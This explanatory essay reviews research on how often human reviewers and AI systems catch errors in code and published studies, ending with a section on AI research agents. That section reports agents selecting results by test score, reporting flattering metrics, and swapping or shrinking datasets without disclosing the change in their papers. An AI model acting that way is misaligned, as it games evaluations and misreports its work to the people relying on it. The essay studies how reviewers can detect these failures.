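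Some of the planted faults were also hard to find by reading. In four of the experiments, readers found only 21% of the spelling mistakes in the programs' messages, while functional testers found 88%. A misspelled message is easier to see on a screen than in the middle of a program, and it would not change the result of an experiment. Excluding these mistakes raises the readers' average in the four experiments from 48% to 52%. Before any correction for the scoring, readers found 60% of the wrong calculations and functional testers found 72%. Wrong calculations are closer to the bugs that matter in research. However, Juristo and colleagues found that faults of the same type could be easy to find in one program and hard to find in another, so a fault's type alone is a weak guide to whether reviewers will find it.

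Other experiments do not show clearly which technique is better. Among the earlier ones listed by Olorisade and colleagues, one from 1976 favoured testing, while those from 1978, 1995 and 1997 showed no clear difference in the number of faults found. Basili suggests that readers did worse in the two from the 1970s because they had no defined method of reading. The share of faults that readers found varied less than the ranking of techniques. It was about half in 1985 and in the Juristo experiments, and in a much more recent experiment 29 developers found a median of 50% of planted issues.

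### Readers who expect someone else to catch the fault

After the 1985 experiment, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made code reading part of its normal work, but to Basili's surprise, this did little to reduce defects. One possible reason was that people read less carefully when they expected testing to catch what they missed. The laboratory checked this in another experiment, where developers who could not test their code afterwards read it more effectively than developers who knew they could.

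The laboratory then had developers read their code but not run it themselves. On the first project, they spent about half of their coding time reading instead of the usual 10%, and the failure rate in later testing fell by 25%. This was one project with many other changes, so the improvement may not all come from better reading.

Two developers read all the code in that project, and both found the same fault in only 26% of cases. Suppose that this is a share of the faults that at least one of them found, that the two were equally good, and that all faults were equally hard to find. If each reader finds a share *d* of the faults independently, both find *d*² of them and at least one finds 2*d* − *d*². Therefore

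$$\frac{d^2}{2d - d^2} = 0.26$$

which gives a *d* of about 0.41. Together the two readers would find about 66% of the faults and miss the other third. The true rates are probably lower, because some faults are easier than others and both readers tend to find the easy ones. A second reader is therefore well worth having, but two approvals are still far from proof that the code is correct.

### Where the fault is in the review

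Reviewers pay more attention to some parts of a code change than others. Most review tools list files alphabetically, and *First Come First Served* reports that later files get fewer comments. This held across pull requests (proposed code changes) from 138 open-source projects, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the changes and several other differences. Because the later files might have had fewer problems, the researchers also planted faults and reversed the order of the files.

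One planted fault was in a function that sets a customer's discount. According to a comment in the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the condition leaves out level 2. Of the 56 people who saw this file first, 34 (61%) found the fault, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who saw it last. The odds of finding it (the number who found it divided by the number who did not) were 64% lower when the file came last.

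The other fault was a missing instruction that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the United Kingdom. 52% of participants found it when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few participants, the difference between position's effects on the two faults could also be due to chance, so the results don't show that position matters for only one kind of fault.

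Although the files were only 44 to 63 lines long, participants had the first one on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last one for 6.1. Most did not think the order of the files had affected their results. Of the 106 participants, 26 found both faults and 30 found neither. These figures may slightly overstate reviewers' ability, because the researchers excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review.

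### What separates caught faults from missed ones

Reviews of real software show which faults people tend to miss, though not how many. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that caught a security fault with 374 that let one through. All of them came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. Because the researchers collected the two groups separately, it would be wrong to conclude that reviewers caught 516 of 890 faults, or 58%. The comparison between types of fault is more useful:

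| Type of security fault | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination of tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Weak control over who has access | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Weak checks on input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
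| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers usually catch faults that a few lines of code are enough to reveal, but tend to miss those they can see only by running the program or understanding a much larger part of it. For example, a call to a dangerous function is wrong wherever it appears, but a line that uses a block of memory looks fine unless the reader knows that another line has already released it.

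The researchers' method probably exaggerates this contrast. They found the faults that reviewers had caught by searching review comments for 105 terms, such as "race" and "overflow", but took the missed ones from a list of known security bugs. They therefore left out any comment that pointed out a missing input check without using one of those terms. Even so, the result for input checks agrees with the experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in which most participants overlooked a missing check for negative numbers.

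Paul and colleagues also looked for features of the reviews that were associated with catching the fault. The odds that reviewers had caught it fell by about a quarter for each additional directory the change touched. The odds were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers expect problems in code that has already had a bug. They were also higher when the reviewer had done more of the file's earlier reviews, or when the author and reviewer had reviewed each other's code more often.

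Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were somewhat less likely to have caught the fault. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that finding security faults requires skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Another possible explanation is that projects send their most difficult changes to their most experienced reviewers. The number of reviewers made no clear difference.

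### Time, memory and reminders

There is only weak evidence that reviewers miss fewer faults when they slow down. In the Chromium OS data, longer reviews were more likely to have caught the fault. However, Paul and colleagues measured a review's length as the time from the submission of a change to its final approval or abandonment, not the time anyone spent reading. Catching a fault lengthens that period, because the author has to fix the fault and send the code back.

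Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, examined review speed using data from the browser Chrome and the software toolkit Qt. They counted a review as rushed if it covered more than 200 lines of code per hour. Neither rushed reviews nor the other features of reviewing they measured had a reliable, direct link with the number of defects found after release. A component's size, its past defects and the number of people who had worked on it predicted these defects much better.

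However, *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published from 2013 to 2025, cites evidence that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. Whether anyone reviews a change may matter more than how long the review takes. But both findings come from records of ordinary work, where people decide which changes to review and how carefully.

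In the 1985 experiment, people who spent longer looking for faults did not find more of them. The professionals averaged 2.75 hours per program across the three techniques, or roughly 80 lines per hour. That is far below the 200-line limit, but they still missed half of the faults. In the file-position experiment, review time also did not predict whether participants found either fault. The researchers did not set the pace in either experiment, and people may take longer because they find the code confusing, so these results cannot show whether the same person would find more faults by slowing down.

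Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind during a task, seems to help people find faults whose parts are spread over several places in the code. *First Come First Served* describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which people with more working memory were better at finding these faults, but the link was weak for other faults. This is consistent with Chromium OS, where reviewers missed most of the faults that required them to connect distant lines.

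Reminders can help reviewers find faults that they would not otherwise look for. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, also described in *First Come First Served*, some participants saw an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. The comment helped them find more bugs of a type that people do not usually check for. They found no fewer bugs of other types, although the researchers had expected them to overlook those. A checklist may work the same way, but it can only remind people of faults its author thought of.

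### When faults are rare

Faults were common in all of these experiments. The four programs from 1985 had about one fault for every 25 lines, and the participants knew they were looking for faults. A reviewer who has read thousands of correct lines has less reason to expect a fault in the next one and may look less carefully.

None of these experiments varied how common the faults were, so they do not show how much this affects detection. Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers' expectations have an effect. Reviewers in Chromium OS did better on bug fixes, and participants in the experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues found far more security problems when asked to look for them. If people find fewer faults when they do not expect any, detection rates will be higher in experiments with many faults than in routine review.

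When faults are rare, a reviewer's precision (the share of reported faults that are real) is also lower, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. A reviewer whose reports are mostly false alarms may become more reluctant to report anything, and so miss more real faults.

### Code written by AI

AI systems make different mistakes from people, so detection rates for human-written code may not apply to AI-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compares large collections of human-written and AI-written code and finds systematic differences in their defects. The AI models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than human developers in Python, the main language of machine-learning research, but about 22,000 more in Java. AI-written code also tends to be more concise and to repeat the same patterns.

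These counts measure how often the code has defects, not how easily a reviewer would notice them. Uniform code could make an unusual line stand out, but it could also encourage people to skim. Reviewers may also lose the benefit of knowing the author. In Chromium OS, reviewers did better when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work, perhaps because they had learned that person's usual mistakes. A reviewer could learn an AI model's mistakes in the same way, but would have to start again whenever a new model makes different ones.

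### What carries over to research code

Reading by stepwise abstraction requires something to compare the code with. In research, the paper's description of the method can partly replace a specification. If a paper states that the researchers scaled the data using only the training set, a reader can work out what the scaling function does, see that it also uses the test data, and report the mismatch. But if the paper states only that they scaled the data, the reader has to know why scaling should exclude the test data.

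Without a detailed specification, the detection rate is likely to fall most for omission faults. Readers in 1985 found 56% of them, but the specification covered each missing piece of code. Few papers describe every step in that much detail. For example, in the case of the unused random seed that Samsonau describes, a paper is unlikely to state which function should receive the seed.

Research bugs also often involve code in more than one place. A line that scales the data can be correct after the data is split into training and test sets but wrong before, and the split may be in another file. Such a bug is more like using a resource after its release, which reviewers in Chromium OS nearly always missed, than like calling a dangerous function. The experiments with small programs probably overstate how often people would find such a bug in a full research project, which may have thousands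 of lines and rely on several large libraries.

Looking at the output also helps less when reviewing an experiment. A tester with a specification can work out what a list routine should return, but nobody knows the correct accuracy of a new method in advance. The professionals in 1985 overlooked 30% of the visible faults even though they could look up the right answer. A reviewer without the right answer can only judge whether the number seems plausible, and both 82.5% and 88.3% do.

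A reviewer who knows the field well may recognize a result that is too good or too bad to be true, an advantage that most participants in these experiments lacked. But this helps only when the bug pushes the result outside the expected range. In the speech-recognition experiment by Papi and colleagues, the false improvement was 0.93 percentage points. That is about what researchers hope for from a new technique, so a reviewer would have little reason to suspect a bug.

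## What people find when they check published research

Researchers who check a published study miss most of its errors, even though they usually know the field and can compare the code with the paper. The best evidence is a randomized experiment from 2024, which Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. In it, 288 researchers in 103 teams spent up to seven hours checking social-science studies that the organizers knew contained coding errors. The average team found about 15% of the known errors in its study.

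### The experiment with 103 teams

The Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of published social science, held seven one-day events between February and November 2024. The participants were professors, postdoctoral researchers, graduate students, and people with doctorates who worked outside universities. The organizers randomly formed teams of about three people who used the same statistics program, either Stata or R, and randomly assigned each team one of three ways of working.

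The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI tools. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT. They uploaded the paper, the code and, where possible, the data, and agreed not to read any of it, although nobody enforced this. ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since far surpassed.

The 12 studies came from leading journals in economics, political science and psychology. The Institute had already found errors in all of them but had not published its findings, so ChatGPT could not have learned about them online. Each team had to run the original code and reproduce a few important results, list any errors in the code or data, and propose and carry out two robustness checks. A robustness check is an extra analysis that tests whether a conclusion still holds after a reasonable change of method.

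| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Almost all the human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the published numbers by running code that contained errors. The organizers had also reproduced the selected results in every study before the events. A successful reproduction was therefore not evidence that the code was correct.

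### What a major error was

Three of the organizers discussed the errors and classified them as major or minor. The organizers called an error major if it could in theory affect the claim that the study tested, for example by changing the outcome variable. Minor errors, such as a missing software package or a wrong file path, are usually easy to fix and do not threaten the claim. A major error could therefore be a bug that changed the result, but correcting it would not necessarily reverse the conclusion.

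Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) give examples in an earlier working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. One of the 12 studies asked whether arrests and convictions deter terrorism in 28 European Union countries. According to the paper, its outcome variable was the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of attacks per person. For a rate *x*, this is

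$$\ln\left(x + \sqrt{x^2 + 1}\right)$$

Researchers often use this function instead of a logarithm because it also works when *x* is zero, where it gives ln(1), or zero. A country without attacks should therefore have an outcome of exactly zero, but in this study such countries had positive values, so the variable was not the one the paper described.

The same study had a second major error. Its terrorism data covered only European Union members, and some countries joined during the study period. For the years before they joined, the researchers entered zero attacks instead of marking the data as missing. Terrorism could then seem to begin when a country joined, even if nothing there had changed. After one of the Institute's reproducers submitted a comment, the journal added an editor's note to the article.

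Another study examined how housing discrimination affects where people live. Its code set the variable for being "of color" to zero for people recorded as either white or "other", so any comparison based on this variable used a mixed group where readers would expect a white one. The analysis also accounted for differences between cities, but it used the city names as typed, with spelling mistakes and inconsistent capitals, so the program treated each spelling as a separate city.

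All of these are silent bugs. So is using a many-to-many merge to combine two tables when the researchers needed a many-to-one merge, a mistake that Brodeur and colleagues consider especially hard for AI to detect. Suppose one table lists people and the other lists facts about their towns. In a many-to-one merge, each town may appear only once in the second table. A many-to-many merge allows repeats, so if a town is in the table twice, its residents may end up in the data twice. The code runs normally, and a reviewer can see the mistake only by knowing what the merged table should look like.

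### How much the teams missed

Because some studies had more errors than others, Brodeur and colleagues also calculated the share of known errors that each team missed, which averaged 84.6%. Their adjusted differences between the groups imply that human-only teams found about 22% of the known errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. The AI-led teams did significantly worse than both other groups, but the difference between the human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be due to chance.

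These rates are far below the 50% or so that people found in the experiments with small programs. Published studies have much more code, often use large datasets with their own quirks, and come without a full specification. In the terrorism study, the paper named the formula for the outcome variable, so a reader could check the values against it. A paper is less likely to mention how the researchers spelled the names of cities.

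Lack of time was probably not the main problem. The human-only teams that reproduced the results took 82 minutes on average, which left more than five hours for the other two tasks. However, teams could leave early, and every participant became a co-author of the article however many errors their team found. Reviewers with more at stake might have kept looking longer. On the other hand, the organizers told the teams that they needed to find errors, a hint that ordinary reviewers do not get.

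The number of major errors found also varied widely between teams. Among the human-only teams, the average was 1.7 and the standard deviation was 2.6, so a few teams must have found many errors while others found few or none. How many errors a single review by a competent team finds therefore depends partly on luck.

The average team reported 1.90 real errors and 0.68 false ones, so about three quarters of the reports were correct. The number of false reports did not differ significantly between the groups, but the AI-led teams found so few real errors that a larger share of their reports was probably false. The organizers chose only studies with errors, so the experiment did not measure how often a team would report errors in a sound study.

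### Teams with and without ChatGPT

Human-only teams found about one more major error per team than AI-assisted teams. The unadjusted difference is 0.95 (*p* = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). After adjusting for the event, the software, team size and members' seniority, Brodeur and colleagues estimate a difference of 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.74. They did not adjust for years of coding experience, which averaged 9.4 in the human-only teams and 8.0 in the AI-assisted teams. That gap may be due to chance, but it could explain a little of the difference in results.

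The 2025 working paper by Brodeur and colleagues gives different counts for the same teams: 1.36 major errors for human-only teams, 0.63 for AI-assisted teams and 0.23 for AI-led teams. Human-only teams found the most minor errors in the working paper, but AI-assisted teams did in the 2026 article. The events were already over, so the changes presumably come from how the organizers counted and classified the teams' reports. The groups rank in the same order on major errors in both versions, so that ranking is more reliable than the result for minor errors.

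In an exploratory analysis in the working paper, the gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams appeared only among Stata users. In the 45 Stata teams, those with ChatGPT found 0.99 fewer major errors than those without AI. In the 58 R teams, they found 0.05 more, with a confidence interval from 0.60 fewer to 0.70 more. These results don't show that ChatGPT is less useful with Stata, because the Stata and R teams also checked different studies, and the errors in the Stata studies may have been easier for people to find on their own.

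The type of error may matter too. Human-only and AI-assisted teams found almost exactly the same number of errors in data preparation. The human-only teams' lead came from errors in the statistical analysis and mismatches between the published numbers and the code's output, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

The experiment does not show why the human-only teams did better. People with ChatGPT may have followed its suggestions instead of looking further, or people without it may have tried harder because they could not leave any work to it. Data on how much the teams used ChatGPT give little reason to prefer either explanation. In the working paper, the AI-assisted teams that used it less found more errors, but in the 2026 article they found fewer, and none of the differences in the article's analysis was significant.

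The experiment is also weak evidence of what AI can do now. Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led results as a lower bound, partly because the teams used a general chatbot rather than a system built for the task. The experiment is better evidence about people, whose abilities have changed less since 2024. Teams of trained researchers working without AI missed almost four fifths of the known errors, even though they had the data, the code and most of a day.

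### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

Journal reviewers often have only the paper. To measure what they find, Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. More than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, took part, and 418 to 522 of them reviewed each report.

According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of academic publishing, reviewers in this 2008 study found an average of 2.6 to about 3 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), depending on the report. For the report with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average still found only about half of the errors.

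Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer independently finds 30% of the errors, two reviewers together find 51% and three find 66%. The real figures are probably lower, as with NASA's pairs of code readers.

The low detection rate does not seem to be due to the planted errors being unusually difficult. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the real deficiencies in how randomized trials were reported. These deficiencies may be less serious than major errors, however, and some reviewers may have noticed one without thinking it worth a comment.

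*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, combined four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found that general training had no detectable effect on the quality of reviews. The training consisted of workshops, training materials, mentoring, or editors' ratings of a reviewer's earlier reviews. In the one trial that measured time, trained reviewers spent 117 minutes on a manuscript and untrained ones 109, a difference that could be due to chance.

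This evidence against training is not strong, because the results differed considerably between the trials, many participants dropped out, and the combined estimate is imprecise. The trials also measured the overall quality of reviews. A reviewer can write a clear, constructive and polite report without noticing the paper's most serious error, so training could in principle improve overall quality without improving error detection, or the reverse.

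Giving reviewers narrower help looks more promising. CONSORT is a set of guidelines on what a report of a randomized trial should contain, and researchers built an online tool that takes reviewers through parts of it. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers trained with this tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The comparison gives the tool an advantage, because the tool directed the junior researchers to the same items the study scored, while ordinary reviewers comment on whatever they consider important.

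*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a trial that added an extra review based on reporting guidelines. The extra review may have slightly improved the papers, but the evidence was not conclusive. Finding a problem improves a paper only if the editor and the authors act on it.

### Errors in published code

The organizers of the 2024 experiment chose only studies with errors. The Institute for Replication has counted errors in a much larger group, 110 papers from leading journals in economics and political science (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*). More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible with the original data and code. Yet about 25% of the studies had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing packages or broken file paths.

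Some of the reproducers had more time than the teams in the 2024 experiment because they worked at the Institute's one-day events, where teams chose a paper about three weeks in advance and could study its data and code before the day. Other reproducers joined the project after the Institute's board of editors recommended them (Brodeur, 2026).

The 25% figure includes only studies in which the reproducers found errors, so the true share is probably higher. If they found errors in only half of the faulty studies, for example, then half of all the studies were faulty. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to think this is possible, since its teams missed most of the known errors. But reviewers need to find only one error to identify a study as faulty, so when studies contain several errors, reviewers can catch a much larger share of the faulty studies than of the errors.

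The share of studies with a bug that changes the result could also be well below 25%, because many coding errors don't change the conclusion. Still, the count shows that coding errors are common even in leading journals and in papers whose authors share their data and code.

Researchers at SCORE, a large project that tests the reliability of social-science research, reran the original code for 143 papers (The New York Times, 2026). About 9% of the results were completely different from the published ones, and another 14% were only roughly the same. A mismatch is a useful warning, but it does not identify the cause. The authors may have made a mistake in the code, copied a number wrongly, or shared a different version of the data.

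The person rerunning the code can also make a mistake. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, had 85 teams reproduce the same study of immigration and policy preferences. Among the teams that received the original code, 4.3% of results differed from the original in sign or in whether they were statistically significant.

Checking also costs money. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 per study to reproduce work from ten top economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editor. These sums pay mainly for confirming that the code produces the published numbers. Searching for errors that this check would miss would take more work.

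### What a reviewer can see without the code

Reviewers of the medical manuscripts found about 30% of the major errors, and human-only teams with data and code found about 22% of the known errors. The difference doesn't show that reading the paper works better, because the medical reviewers were looking for errors that Schroter and colleagues had put in the text, while the teams were looking for errors that were mostly in the code and data. Someone with only the paper would have had little chance of finding most of those.

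The examples in this section require different materials:

| Error | What a reviewer needs in order to see it |
|---|---|
| A report of a trial omits important information about the method | The paper |
| A published number has the wrong sign | The paper and the code's output |
| The outcome variable does not follow the formula in the paper | The paper, and the code or data |
| The code groups people recorded as "other" with white people | The code, and an understanding of what the variable should mean |
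| Zeros stand in for missing years | The code or data, and knowledge of which countries the source covers |
| One city appears under several spellings | The data |

Readers can sometimes detect a coding error from the paper alone. A wrong sign may contradict the text, or a table may report more people than the study recruited. But the formula described in the terrorism study was correct, so readers could not tell from the description that the data did not follow it. A well-written paper can make this kind of error harder to suspect, because it describes what the researchers meant to do.

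Reviewers need to read the paper and the code together. A line of code that gives two groups the value zero is correct if the study compares one group with everyone else, but it is an error if the paper describes a different comparison. For errors such as misspelled cities, reviewers also need to open the data. AI reviewers also benefit from seeing more than the paper. In tests by Luo and colleagues, they did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone.

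A reviewer without the code can try to write new code from the paper's description. Breznau and colleagues gave some teams only a description of the methods and results, and 89.3% of those teams' results matched the original in sign and significance, compared with 95.7% for the teams with the code. Unlike rerunning the original code, writing new code does not automatically repeat its mistakes. But when the results differ, the reviewer cannot easily tell whether the original code is wrong, the description is incomplete, or the new code has a bug.

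## Errors in experiments that AI agents run

AI agents can now do all the engineering for a machine-learning experiment, and a bug in the code is only one kind of error they can make. An agent may also swap the dataset, report only the best of several runs, or describe a failure as a success. The code can be correct in each of these cases, so a reviewer needs a record of what the agent did as well as the program it wrote.

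### How a research agent works

A research agent is a language model connected to a program that runs the commands and code the model writes. The program returns the output, and the model uses it to choose the next step. This loop can continue for days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and a computer with web access. The agents could also rent processors for large experiments and hand parts of the work to other agents.

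On the way from the question to the finished paper, an agent makes many decisions that a reviewer may want to check:

| Stage | What the agent decides | Where a reviewer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What would answer the question | The instructions and the logs |
| Data | Which datasets to use, and how much of them | The code and the logs |
| Code | How to prepare the data, train and test | The code |
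| Runs | How many attempts to make, and with which settings | The logs |
| Selection | Which attempt to develop and report | The logs, and the code of the agent system itself |
| Write-up | What to claim and what to leave out | The paper, next to all of the above |

Reviewers can ask a human author about steps that the paper leaves out. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues that this works badly with agents, because an agent's explanation may not match how it reached its result, and the agent has no reputation to lose by giving a wrong one. Mo therefore wants research tools to record every prompt, output and decision automatically. Such records should be easier to keep for agents than for people, whose abandoned attempts often leave no trace, because an agent's work already passes through a program that can store it.

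However, the record may be far too long to read. Mo proposes automated checks on everything, human review of random samples and flagged items, and full review only for high-stakes claims. Nobody has yet shown how many errors such a system would catch.

Agents make ordinary coding mistakes too. Mo cites research by Tambon and colleagues, who found that 35% of AI-written code was less robust than human-written code. More than 90% of the deficiencies were caused by omission faults, in which the code lacked a conditional check, such as a test for an unusual input.

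### A made-up task with known answers

To study the other decisions, Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have appeared in any language model's training data. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether each row is labelled "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The agent must develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers wrote the rules and made the data, they knew how well an honest experiment could do.

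They gave this task to two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four failures: choosing convenient benchmarks, training on test data, reporting only a flattering measure of success, and using test scores to choose which experiment to report. Both systems ran on language models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the rates below show which failures can happen but may not reflect how often they happen now.

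For the first failure, the researchers asked the agents to choose four datasets from a list of 20. The datasets varied in difficulty, had meaningless names, and appeared in a new random order each time. Each came with an invented best score from earlier work, which was higher for easier datasets. Difficulty had little effect on Agent Laboratory's choices. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list. The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easy datasets. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices when it could see the earlier scores, and 18% when it could not.

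Either habit could change the conclusion, though neither is a bug in the experiment's code. A method that works on four easy datasets may fail on the other 16, and readers can't tell if the paper covers only the four.

To test the choice of measure, the researchers defined two equally reasonable kinds of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. They then mislabelled some test items so that the two measures would disagree. In one version, a simple model scored 66.6% on the first measure and 61.6% on the second, so an agent could gain five points by reporting only the first.

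They found no evidence that either system did this on purpose. Agent Laboratory was again sensitive to the order of the measures in its instructions. It reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where that measure came first, but reported both in 17 of the 20 runs where the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, including some it had made up.

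### Swapped data

Luo and colleagues tested whether agents had trained on test data by secretly reversing the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%, because it would disagree with every wrong label. A score clearly above that would suggest that the agent had used the test labels.

Each system did 20 runs. The researchers found no case of training on test data, but both systems sometimes changed the data. Besides the Agent Laboratory runs with a synthetic dataset and a reduced one, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or made its own in five runs. Three of those five runs scored 100% and a fourth scored 97.5%. Some of the resulting papers did not disclose the change.

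A score of 100% is obviously suspicious to someone who knows that the ceiling is 70%, but in ordinary research nobody knows the ceiling. Agent Laboratory's run with synthetic data scored 66%, which would not look suspicious even to someone who knew the ceiling.

Smaller leaks can also stay below the ceiling. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 55% on a task where guessing would give 50%. A leak that added ten points to one of those scores would still have left it well under the ceiling.

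### Choosing the winner by its test score

Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a built-in scoring step to pick the one to develop further or report. Researchers normally make such choices using validation data, a part of the dataset separate from the training and test data, and use the test data only once at the end.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the two systems did the same. From each of 20 projects, they took five versions that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They recorded which version each system picked, then reversed the test scores so that the best version on training and validation data now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the reversal.

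| Version that the system picked | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on training and validation data, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst on training and validation data, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

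Both systems clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. In Roth's comparison, this kind of data leakage did far more damage than early scaling.

A simple calculation shows where the inflation comes from. Suppose an agent tries five versions of a method that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of

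$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. If the five scores vary independently, the highest will be 1.16 standard errors above the true value on average, so the agent will report about 81.5%. With 20 versions, it will report about 82.4%. The real inflation is usually smaller, because similar methods tend to get the same items wrong. But a baseline that the agent ran only once gets no such help, so the comparison favours the new method just as it would if a bug lowered the baseline's score.

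A reviewer could read every line of the winning experiment without finding this problem, because the agent system chooses the winner and the evidence of that choice is in the logs of the versions that lost.

### Why the paper hides these failures

Luo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as an AI reviewer, giving it separate instructions for each failure, including rules on what to look for. For each failure they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained the failure. The model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

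| Failure | Detection rate, paper alone | False-alarm rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

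When given only the paper, the model flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones. It did slightly better than guessing on benchmarks, presumably because a paper has to name the datasets it used. It did worse than guessing on data leakage, but the difference was too small to mean much. Adding the logs and code raised the share of correct judgments from 57.5% to 72.5% for benchmarks, from 45.5% to 80% for leakage, from 49% to 73.5% for measures, and from 53.5% to 70% for selection.

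The poor result for leakage was partly due to the test's design. The two systems had produced no cases of it, so the researchers created some by changing the code to put test data into the training set and altering the logs to match. They do not mention altering the papers, and if they didn't, the paper-only reviewer had no evidence of the leak. An accidental leak can be just as invisible in a real paper.

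When an agent selects the version with the best test score, the paper describes only that version and omits the others. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the reported result with every attempt in the logs. That may be why reviewers had the lowest detection rate for this failure even when they had all the material.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the logs and how much from the code, because the model always received both or neither. The model was also told which failure to look for, which made the task easier than ordinary reviewing. Half of the projects were faulty. If only one in ten had been, more than three quarters of the model's flags would have been false, even with the logs and code.

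### Newer agents and weak evidence

Later agents are much better at engineering, but their conclusions can still go beyond their evidence. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, and asked researchers who had worked on those papers to review the results. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help, but the reviewers gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

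One agent studied how to detect when new data differ from the data a model can handle. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents often rejected promising ideas after testing them on small datasets with weak methods.

A weak test can lead an agent to report that a useful method does not work, even when the code has no bugs. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on separate sets of 200 items each. The difference has a standard error of about four points, twice the size of the true improvement. The agent would have about an 8% chance of finding a significant difference in either direction. If it then reports that the new method does not work, a reviewer who checks only the code will find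 nothing wrong.

Two episodes in the logs resemble the bugs and unfair comparisons that reverse results in human research. In one, an agent repeated an experiment that had given a negative result, this time on a second model, and the result seemed to reverse. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agent then checked its statistics and found an error. In the other, an agent's main claim was about controlling a language model's personality traits. After an AI reviewer demanded stronger experiments, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the new results overturned the claim.

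These episodes show that agents can catch serious errors in their own work. But a sudden reversal is a good reason to look for a mistake. If the same error had confirmed the negative finding, the agent would have had less reason to check, and the experiment doesn't show whether it still would have.

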